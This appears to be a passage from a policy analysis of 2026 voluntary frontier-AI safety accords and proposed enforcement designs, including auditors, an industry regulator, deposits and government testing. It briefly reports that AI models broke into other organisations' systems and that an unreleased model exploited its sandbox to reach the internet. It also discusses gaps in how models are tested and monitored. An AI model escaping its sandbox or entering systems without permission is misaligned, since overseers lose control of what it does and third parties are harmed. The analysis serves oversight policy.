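4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

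The board committee is the most promising part. INPO privately warned two executives about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for more than two years, and its criticism carried more weight once the company's directors formed a committee. OpenAI may have had a similar problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns from inside the company months before its models broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to dismiss such concerns if the safety team and the auditor both reported to directors.

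But the directors need to be independent in practice. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him. The commitments also don't give the committee explicit power to halt a training run, or require it to publish what it learns.

The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. For example, if a company decides to check a model for dangerous biological knowledge only after it has finished training, and does so every time, that control is operating as intended. Auditors of the chemical makers' Responsible Care code similarly confirmed that a company had a management system but did not require any particular level of emissions.

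The clause on hacking is the accord's most precise because it describes a result. The signatories had recently had trouble meeting it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. An outside company can recognise a breach of this clause if its own systems are the target. Fortune reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

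Existing law may also penalize a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though its models acted autonomously. If they win, the penalty will come from a court and will not depend on the accord.

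### The companies that did not sign

The six signatories did not include Microsoft or Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 White House promises, or any Chinese or European developer. If danger depends mainly on the leading company, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, Microsoft's and Amazon's absence is less serious than it would be in a pollution agreement, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest public models, all signed. But a company outside the accord could catch up, and it has not promised to let an auditor monitor its progress.

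Nvidia's position is unusual because it earns most of its money by selling chips to other developers. Large chemical makers partly enforced their industry's code by demanding better practices from distributors that depended on them. Nvidia could put similar pressure on AI developers that need its chips, but the accord covers only how a company manages its own models. If the signatories jointly asked Nvidia to stop supplying a careless developer, they would also risk an antitrust suit for organising a boycott.

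The accord itself carries much less antitrust risk, because each company runs its own controls, hires its own auditor and decides when to release its models. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably be most interested in the regular meetings on standards and in Huang's remark after the signing that developers were "moving together as one".

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", but the government announced no way to enforce it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that Trump did not name the FTC, which polices deceptive claims.

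Moral pressure can work on a company that cannot avoid the people judging it. Nuclear chief executives had to hear INPO's grades in front of their peers, and a low grade raised their companies' insurance premiums. The AI companies will meet regularly too, but nobody will grade them. An AI company that cuts corners may also be taking its rivals' customers, whereas a careless utility was not taking customers from utilities in other states.

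The participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, who earlier that month had challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Outside opinion was also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary route to a self-regulatory standard but thought it left important questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

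Much of the accord may have required little change from the strongest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks and had promised earlier in September to admit outside evaluators. For them, the main new obligations are an audit of their controls and reports to a board committee. The accord probably requires more change from xAI, whose framework set no conditions for halting development.

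### The task force sets dates

The accord contained no deadlines. Follow-up went to a government task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who was skeptical of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the count runs from that day, they end on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on the control of AI models and accountability for them.

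It also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government has powers it could use against a company that ignored this, and in June it took export-control action over Anthropic's latest models. But no rule links such powers to a breach of the accord, so a company cannot tell what the consequences of a breach would be.

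The task force and all six signatories met on 3 December and agreed on dates. The table follows the summary of the White House's statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
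| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Under the statement, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Because each company promised only to "aim" for a meeting, it could still claim to have kept this promise if its committee never met.

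Press reports differed on how binding the other dates were. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them "binding". Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called them "official" deadlines for a "nonbinding accord". Semafor's description is more accurate, because the pledges are still voluntary. LaCasse also noted that nobody knew what would happen, if anything, to a company that missed a deadline.

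The threat of legislation may have helped produce the deadlines. In September, Trump opposed new AI rules and Congress was deadlocked, so companies had little reason to fear a law. In November, Democrats won control of the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January, between the two sets of deadlines, though Trump can still veto its bills. The timing fits the pattern at NASD, which tended to improve when the SEC or Congress was about to act, but it does not prove that the election caused the companies to agree.

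### What the dates leave open

Outsiders can easily verify that a company has hired an auditor if the company names the firm, but they learn little about the audit from that. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its own deadline and receive the first findings two years later. The derivatives dealers' 2005 deadlines, by contrast, applied to the result, which was the number of trades still unconfirmed.

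Another problem is that the minimum standards and the board committee's meeting are both due by 31 January. Unless a company finishes its standards early, the auditor will have no time to test them before the meeting, and the directors will have only plans to review. A second meeting a few months later would be more useful, but the December statement gives no date for one.

It is also unclear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same for every company. If each company writes its own, the least careful one can set a low minimum and meet it. A common minimum would solve this, and the companies could agree on one at their regular meetings. Common safety standards are probably lawful if each company still decides for itself what to release.

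Two people who audit technology companies wanted rules for AI auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) asked who would audit the AI auditors and called the gap a "giant loophole". In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argued that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both have a commercial interest, since accreditation rules could bring work to established firms and keep out newcomers. Their argument still holds. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million and a superficial one costs $1 million. If either satisfies the accord, a company that only wants to meet the deadline will buy the cheaper one, and the thorough auditor must cut its standards or lose the client. A company that wants to know whether its controls work would pay more, but an outsider who checks only whether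 each company hired an auditor could not tell the two apart.

The dates do make false statements easier to expose. If a company claimed to have hired an auditor when it had not, a regulator could disprove the claim with one document. Such a claim could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and publicly traded companies also risk lawsuits if they mislead investors. These laws would not punish a company that missed a date and said so.

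### A disclosure about cryptography

At the same meeting, officials and the companies discussed recent AI discoveries about the security of cryptography, which protects information sent over the internet. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models from each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. The companies had told the government first and withheld their methods.

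The two rivals disclosed this although the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement did not require them to. Disclosure may have been easier because each had made a similar discovery, so neither revealed much to the other. A company that alone had found a dangerous capability would give up more by revealing it, so this disclosure is only modest evidence that voluntary reporting will work in future.

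### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies signed two more joint documents in Europe that autumn and winter. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

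The promise to share alerts could be valuable because one company's incident often reveals a weakness that others have too, but its value depends on companies agreeing about what is serious. The promise of testing is weaker than the accord's because a company can decide that testing was not appropriate for a particular model, whereas under the accord every signatory should have an outside auditor.

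The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed. The ten principles include protecting the environment, respecting human dignity and keeping people in control of AI. Under the principles, developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

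LaCasse reported that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they do, their wording would make them hard to enforce, because almost every developer already describes its models as safe and honest. The principle of human control is more specific, and a model that broke out of a test environment would seem to violate it. But the developer could reply that it had regained control, and the principles do not define how much control is enough.

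The king described "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the negotiations. The debate may have been useful even if the text is vague, because companies that argue over a principle learn more about where their rivals stand.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three documents. Google signed the accord and the Dumfries House Principles but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed both European documents but not the accord. Together the documents cover more companies than any one of them, but the companies have not all made the same commitments. Google has promised an outside audit but has not joined the Paris Call's system of alerts, while Microsoft has joined the alert system but has not promised an outside audit. A company can also sign only the documents that suit it and still appear to be cooperating.

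### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

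Anthropic also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more powerful. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

This was a change for Anthropic, whose revised safety policy did not require a delay while a close competitor had weak safeguards. Sacks had challenged the company to slow down first, and it did so on a small scale.

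The effect on the wider race may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

When one company delays and its rivals don't, most of the benefit can disappear. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 8 June. If Anthropic starts six weeks later, it gets there in mid-July, but the rival still gets there on 8 June, so the world gains only one week. If the rival would have arrived first anyway, the world gains no time. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time because its smaller experiments continue.

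The 14-day wait differs because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic completed a frontier model every four months, its researchers would be without the newest one for roughly 12 per cent of the time. They would still have the previous model, so their work would slow by much less than that. The wait could be more useful as a safety measure than as a way to slow development, since it gives evaluators two weeks to look for problems before researchers use the model to help build its successor.

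Anthropic's rivals continued to make promises about supervision. On 3 December the accord's other five signatories accepted dates for teams, auditors and standards, but none of these commitments requires a company to delay training. According to LaCasse, OpenAI published its views on AI regulation at about the same time as Amodei's essay. A statement in favour of regulation does not slow the company that makes it, but a law that slowed every company would help Anthropic recover the ground it had given up.

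### Whether a costly act is better evidence

Outsiders can learn more about a company's beliefs from an action that costs it money than from a signature, but only if an insincere company would not have done the same. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion in lost sales and earns $400 million in goodwill from customers, regulators and possible recruits. A company that cares only about profit will not delay, but one that also values the extra safety at more than $600 million will. If the goodwill is worth $1.2 billion, both companies will delay, and outsiders cannot tell from the delay which one is sincere.

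It is hard to estimate how much the goodwill was worth to Anthropic. The company was preparing to go public, and a reputation for caution might attract some investors and customers, but other investors might worry that it had stopped releasing its newest models to the public. Anthropic could also have needed more time for ordinary reasons, such as unfinished security work, and presented the delay as restraint. Its decision is therefore some evidence that it was sincere, but doesn't prove it.

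Despite the AI Futures Project's low estimate, the act is still a sacrifice for Anthropic, which bears the full disadvantage of starting six weeks late. The benefit to everyone else shrinks because its rivals keep going. A company that wanted only publicity could probably have got it with less sacrifice.

Signing the accord does little to distinguish companies that fear the technology from those that do not, because all six signed even though their leaders had taken very different positions on whether AI should slow down. Zuckerberg had not joined the leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, yet he and Amodei signed the same accord 17 days later.

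A joint document can still do more for safety than one company acting alone, because it can hold rivals to the same rule. A company that delays alone must trust its rivals not to take advantage, and can risk only a short delay. If a rival matched Anthropic's six-week delay and evaluators confirmed both, each company would have better evidence about the other than it has now. The two could then try a longer delay, although agreeing to one might be illegal.

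### The five tests

| Test | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six US companies, without Microsoft or Amazon | Ten companies, without Google or Meta | Several leading developers, including Google and Microsoft | One company |
| Precision | Dates for teams, auditors and standards; a clear aim on hacking | Testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines | Broad principles | At least six weeks for training; 14 days for each new model |
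| Verification | Auditors that each company chooses, with no date for their findings | Companies' own alerts about incidents | No clear system of checks | Difficult from outside, except for the pause on releases |
| Penalty | None announced | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |
| Cost of leaving | Bad publicity and perhaps trouble with the government | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

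Anthropic's steps are the most precise of the four, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has started pretraining a model. The embedded evaluators it promised in September could check this, provided they have the same access as employees and permission to publish what they see. Customers will notice if Anthropic breaks its pause on general releases by selling a new model, but Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough to end the pause.

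The accord has the best chance of becoming stricter, since it already has regular meetings, a government task force and a role for outside auditors. Researchers found no clear benefit from Responsible Care's compulsory outside audits. Auditors of AI companies could do better if they test what the models do, but the signatories have not yet agreed to let auditors judge whether a company's controls are strong enough.

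## Proposals to give the AI pledges inspectors and penalties

The signatories of the White House Accord choose their own auditors, and nobody has announced a penalty for a company that breaks its pledges. Several proposals from earlier in 2026 would go further. Some would put an industry body under government supervision, like FINRA, or have industry experts inspect each company, as INPO does for nuclear plants. Companies could also stake money on their pledges, or the government could take charge of testing.

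To compare these designs, suppose a company must spend 30 days testing a new model for biological and cybersecurity dangers before releasing it. After 10 days, a rival launches a competing model, so the company releases its own without finishing the tests. Releasing 20 days early is worth $50 million a day, or $1 billion in all.

### What an inspector could check today

This breach is easy to detect because the release is public and the test results are missing from the records. It would be much harder to detect if the company kept the untested model private and used it to help build the next one. The table shows what an inspector with good access could check and what would remain uncertain.

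| Subject | What an inspector could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Compare declared training runs with chip logs and cloud bills | Whether the company uses undeclared computers, and what each computation was for |
| Internal deployment | Read access logs and interview staff | Whether the logs are complete, and how much the model speeds up research |
| Test results | Repeat the company's tests and add secret ones | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests |
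| Security | Hire hackers to attack the company's systems | Whether a more capable attacker would find another way in |

Most evaluators do not have such access. Companies grant it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. An evaluator that depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

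Companies' internal use of AI is the largest gap. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Companies could make false disclosures, but inspectors would have specific claims to check against the logs.

Another problem is that a company might test one version of a model and sell another. Attestation, a technical record that lets an outsider confirm which model a computer is running, could help with this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares checks on each AI deployment to aviation's checks on each flight, and expects aviation's procedures to carry over with adjustments. Even if attestation confirms that a company is running the model that passed, the tests may have been poor.

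The tests themselves are a harder problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and that rapid change makes testing before release "a moving target". The Institute for Security and Technology finds no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even cyber and biological capabilities. A rule that requires 30 days of testing can therefore leave unclear what the tests should measure and how.

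An incident with an OpenAI model in July 2026 showed that existing tests could miss risks. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the unreleased model was instructed to post a result on GitHub, a public website for code, but was running in a sandbox that blocked internet access. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of models that work for long periods, and it paused the model's deployment to build new safeguards.

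### An industry regulator under government supervision

Thomas, writing in Lawfare in April 2026, argues that any AI regulator must solve four problems:

1. Competition punishes a company that spends longer on safety.
2. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could close the gap.
3. AI changes faster than legislation.
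4. Some harms may be irreversible, so a lawsuit afterwards would come too late.

Thomas proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Congress would create an agency to supervise it and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join. Membership fees would let the SRO pay market wages, and members' safety staff could help write the rules for audits. As at FINRA, small rule changes, such as a new version of a test, would take effect immediately, while larger ones would first need the agency's approval.

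In the example, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO failed to act, perhaps because the company had influential allies on its board, the agency could go to court to have the model suspended. The company could not escape by resigning from the SRO, which in an extreme case could bar it from operating.

The suspension would probably deter the company more than the fine. FINRA's fines in 2024 totaled less than a tenth of the $1 billion the company gained. A 60-day suspension would cost the company $3 billion at the same daily rate and would give its rival the advantage the company had tried to avoid giving it.

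Hassabis proposed a gentler version that July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

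In the voluntary stage, the company in the example would face no formal penalty. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Without a date or a measurable condition for making the rules mandatory, companies could keep disputing whether the tests were reliable enough.

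Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, Altman and Musk praised it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end". The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord that followed in September did not create one.

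#### Who would control it

The most serious objection is that the largest companies would control their own regulator. Two criticisms of FINRA cited by Kahn give this fear some support. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. And when FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may have an interest in judging FINRA harshly.

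Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would move some of that influence into a public process. An agency could also watch a dozen AI companies more closely than the SEC can watch more than 3,000 brokerages, but each AI company would have much more power than each brokerage has. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board, so a body with 12 members would need at least 13 independent directors for an outside majority.

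Such a public majority may not last. FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives regain control of its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The change would undo a safeguard adopted after the Nasdaq pricing scandal.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating funding as well as voting. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral, non-industry money would fund the people who define what counts as safe. This would protect the standards better than independent directors alone, though someone would have to provide that outside money every year. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation "but never the entire thing".

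### Inspection by peers

A body like INPO could begin without a new law. Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons from voluntary safety work, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, using accident statistics, case histories and regulators' documents. They conclude that industry bodies can help govern frontier AI because companies have expertise and resources that others lack. They address five of their seven recommendations to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

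An AI version of INPO would need permanent inspectors, supported by engineers borrowed from member companies. A team might spend two weeks at a company, watch how staff handled a simulated escape by a model, and give the company a grade that its rivals' chief executives would see. The borrowed engineers would then take useful practices back to their employers.

In the example, the inspectors would give the company a low grade and ask its chief executive for an explanation. If that failed, they could go to the board. Meanwhile the model would stay on sale and the company would keep the $1 billion. The Peach Bottom case suggests that a peer body for AI would need the support of a regulator, or of insurers and large customers that refused to deal with a company after a bad inspection.

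Rivalry is another obstacle, since an engineer on loan from OpenAI could learn Anthropic's research plans while checking its safeguards. Inspectors could instead come from independent organisations such as METR, though they might know less about how the companies' systems work. A compromise would be to let rivals' engineers inspect only security and incident handling. In these areas, a company can learn much from its competitors' experience, and inspectors have less reason to see how the company trains its models.

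Aviation offers another way to make companies more open. *Beyond Training* cites research by Chatzipanagiotis that recommends separating incident reports from legal liability and giving investigations to an independent authority. People are more likely to report a mistake if the report will not be used against them. But a company that deliberately skips its tests has not made a mistake, so it should still be held responsible for the breach, even if its report is protected.

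### Deposits, damages and insurance

Companies could also set penalties by contract, as Han and colleagues suggested for their model of voluntary pledges. For example, each company might deposit $2 billion with an independent trustee, and the companies might agree on an evaluator to certify that each had finished its tests. A company that released a model before certification would lose its deposit, and one that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice to get its money back. The trustee could pay forfeited deposits into a public fund for safety research, so that rivals would not profit from accusing each other.

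The company in the example would forfeit its $2 billion deposit to gain $1 billion, so it would do better to finish the tests. The same deposit would not deter a secret breach. If using an untested model internally were also worth $1 billion and the evaluator had a one-in-four chance of detecting it, the deposit would have to exceed $4 billion.

A deposit is easier to enforce than a fine because the trustee already holds the money and does not have to collect it from a company in another country. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far larger than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and the other companies' loss from an early release would be hard to estimate. The contract would also carry antitrust risk because it is an agreement between competitors, and the company most determined to race could decline to sign it.

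Insurance would work differently, because an insurer has its own money at stake. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to borrow from nuclear liability law. That law often makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. An insurer could then charge AI companies less if they did well in inspections, as NEIL does for nuclear plants.

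Thomas doubts that private insurers could cover a catastrophe. They offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. Suppose an AI company bought $500 million of cover and its premium rose from 2 to 6 per cent because it skipped tests. It would pay an extra $20 million a year, which is trivial if skipping the tests gained it $1 billion. The threat of cancelling the policy would be a much stronger deterrent, but only if the company could not operate without insurance.

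Insurers also need good information to set prices. Thomas points out that cybersecurity insurers struggled for decades with data that was secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. They have recently reduced their customers' risk, mainly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. AI insurers could probably do the same for a company with careless security, but they would find it much harder to judge a capability that no model had shown before.

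A third option is shared residual liability, under which the other companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and its developer could pay $200 billion, three rivals would owe $100 billion each. Those rivals would have a strong reason to stop the company in the example from skipping its tests, even before anything went wrong. After Three Mile Island, utilities that had in effect insured each other developed a similar interest in the safety of each other's plants.

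Thomas objects that the companies would be building a self-regulatory organization through private bargaining, without the public having a say. Moral hazard is another problem, because a company might take more risks if its rivals shared the bill. All of these liability schemes also depend on somebody being able to pay. A company worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $500 billion or $5 trillion.

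### Government testing with power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a government regulator with stronger powers from the beginning, which would regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Frontier models would undergo mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, and the government could block or reverse a release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasted this "FAA for AI" with Hassabis's "FINRA for AI", which would begin with voluntary tests.

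The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations for a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would examine four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and could ask questions. They would publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

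Under this plan, the company in the example would break the rules by releasing the model without the required evaluation. The agency would not need to prove that the model was dangerous, which could take months. It could seek a fine and stop the company from releasing further models until it had completed the evaluation. In an extreme case, it could restrict access to the model already on sale. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for these remedies, with a faster procedure if a catastrophe seemed imminent. At $50 million a day, the company would earn another $1.5 billion during a month's delay in court, so the speed of the court procedure matters as much as the size of the fine.

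The plan also addresses a weakness in the accord, which lets a company choose a lenient auditor. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would have the Commerce Department license the organisations that assess the largest developers. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would discourage leniency, since an assessor that went easy on one client could lose the licence it needs to work for the others.

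But the bill requires assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could disagree widely about both. If one put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 per cent and the other at 0.01 per cent, their estimates of the expected loss would be $10 billion and $100 million.

#### Slowness and arbitrary power

Critics doubt that the government could do this work. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems cannot properly detect the risks or judge companies' safeguards. The director of CAISI, the federal body that tests models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Anthropic proposes using private evaluators while the government builds its own capacity. The Institute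 for Security and Technology thinks government assessments could be faster than creating a new private profession, since there are only about five frontier developers.

Any new law would also take time to work. The *FRONTIER Act* would allow 180 days for the main rules and a year for large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A company that released a frontier model every four months would release about three before its framework was due. An SRO could change its rules faster than Congress can change a law, but Congress would first have to make membership compulsory by law.

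Officials could also block models arbitrarily. Claims Journal reports that the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. Anthropic's plan would let the agency act only on specific violations, require equal treatment of equally capable models, and let companies appeal quickly to a court. These protections would make decisions more predictable, though appeals could delay justified bans.

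### Small developers, open models and foreign companies

Inspection costs take a larger share of a small company's budget. A $20 million set of tests would take 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power and chemicals, warns that overly strict requirements could keep small firms out. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance adds little to the barrier to entry. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a growing company would still face the full cost when it crossed the threshold.

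If the model in the example were open-weight, meaning anyone could download it, a suspension would come too late because users could keep running their copies. Inspectors would have to finish before the release, or the penalty would have to be large enough to prevent it. Hassabis would apply the tests to both open and closed frontier models and give open-source developers seats on the board. Those seats would help the developers argue against rules that were needlessly hard on them, but published models still could not be recalled.

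Foreign companies would have to comply if passing the tests became a condition of selling in the United States. Kahn suggests that other countries might also rely on the American decisions, as many drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies would probably hesitate to accept the judgement of a body that American companies fund. A government that builds a model for its own military does not need American customers, so none of these designs would apply to it without a treaty.

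### The five tests

The table applies the five tests to the main version of each design. The SRO and government columns show how those designs would do if Congress made participation compulsory.

| Test | Supervised SRO | Peer inspection | Contract with deposits | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every company above a legal threshold | Companies that join | Companies that sign | Every company above a legal threshold |
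| Precision | Detailed rules that can change quickly | Inspectors' judgement | The terms of the contract | Clear duty to test, but no agreed measure for some dangers |
| Verification | The SRO's staff or outside auditors | Permanent inspectors and borrowed engineers | An evaluator that the companies agree on | Government testers or licensed evaluators |
| Penalty | Suspension, fines or a ban | A low grade | Loss of the deposit | Fines and blocked releases |
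| Cost of leaving | Loss of the right to operate | Bad publicity, unless insurers or customers require membership | No refund until the notice period ends | No way to resign |

Companies could start peer inspections or sign a deposit contract without waiting for Congress, but they could not make a reluctant rival take part. If that rival released an untested model, the inspectors would have no right to enter its offices and the trustee would hold none of its money.
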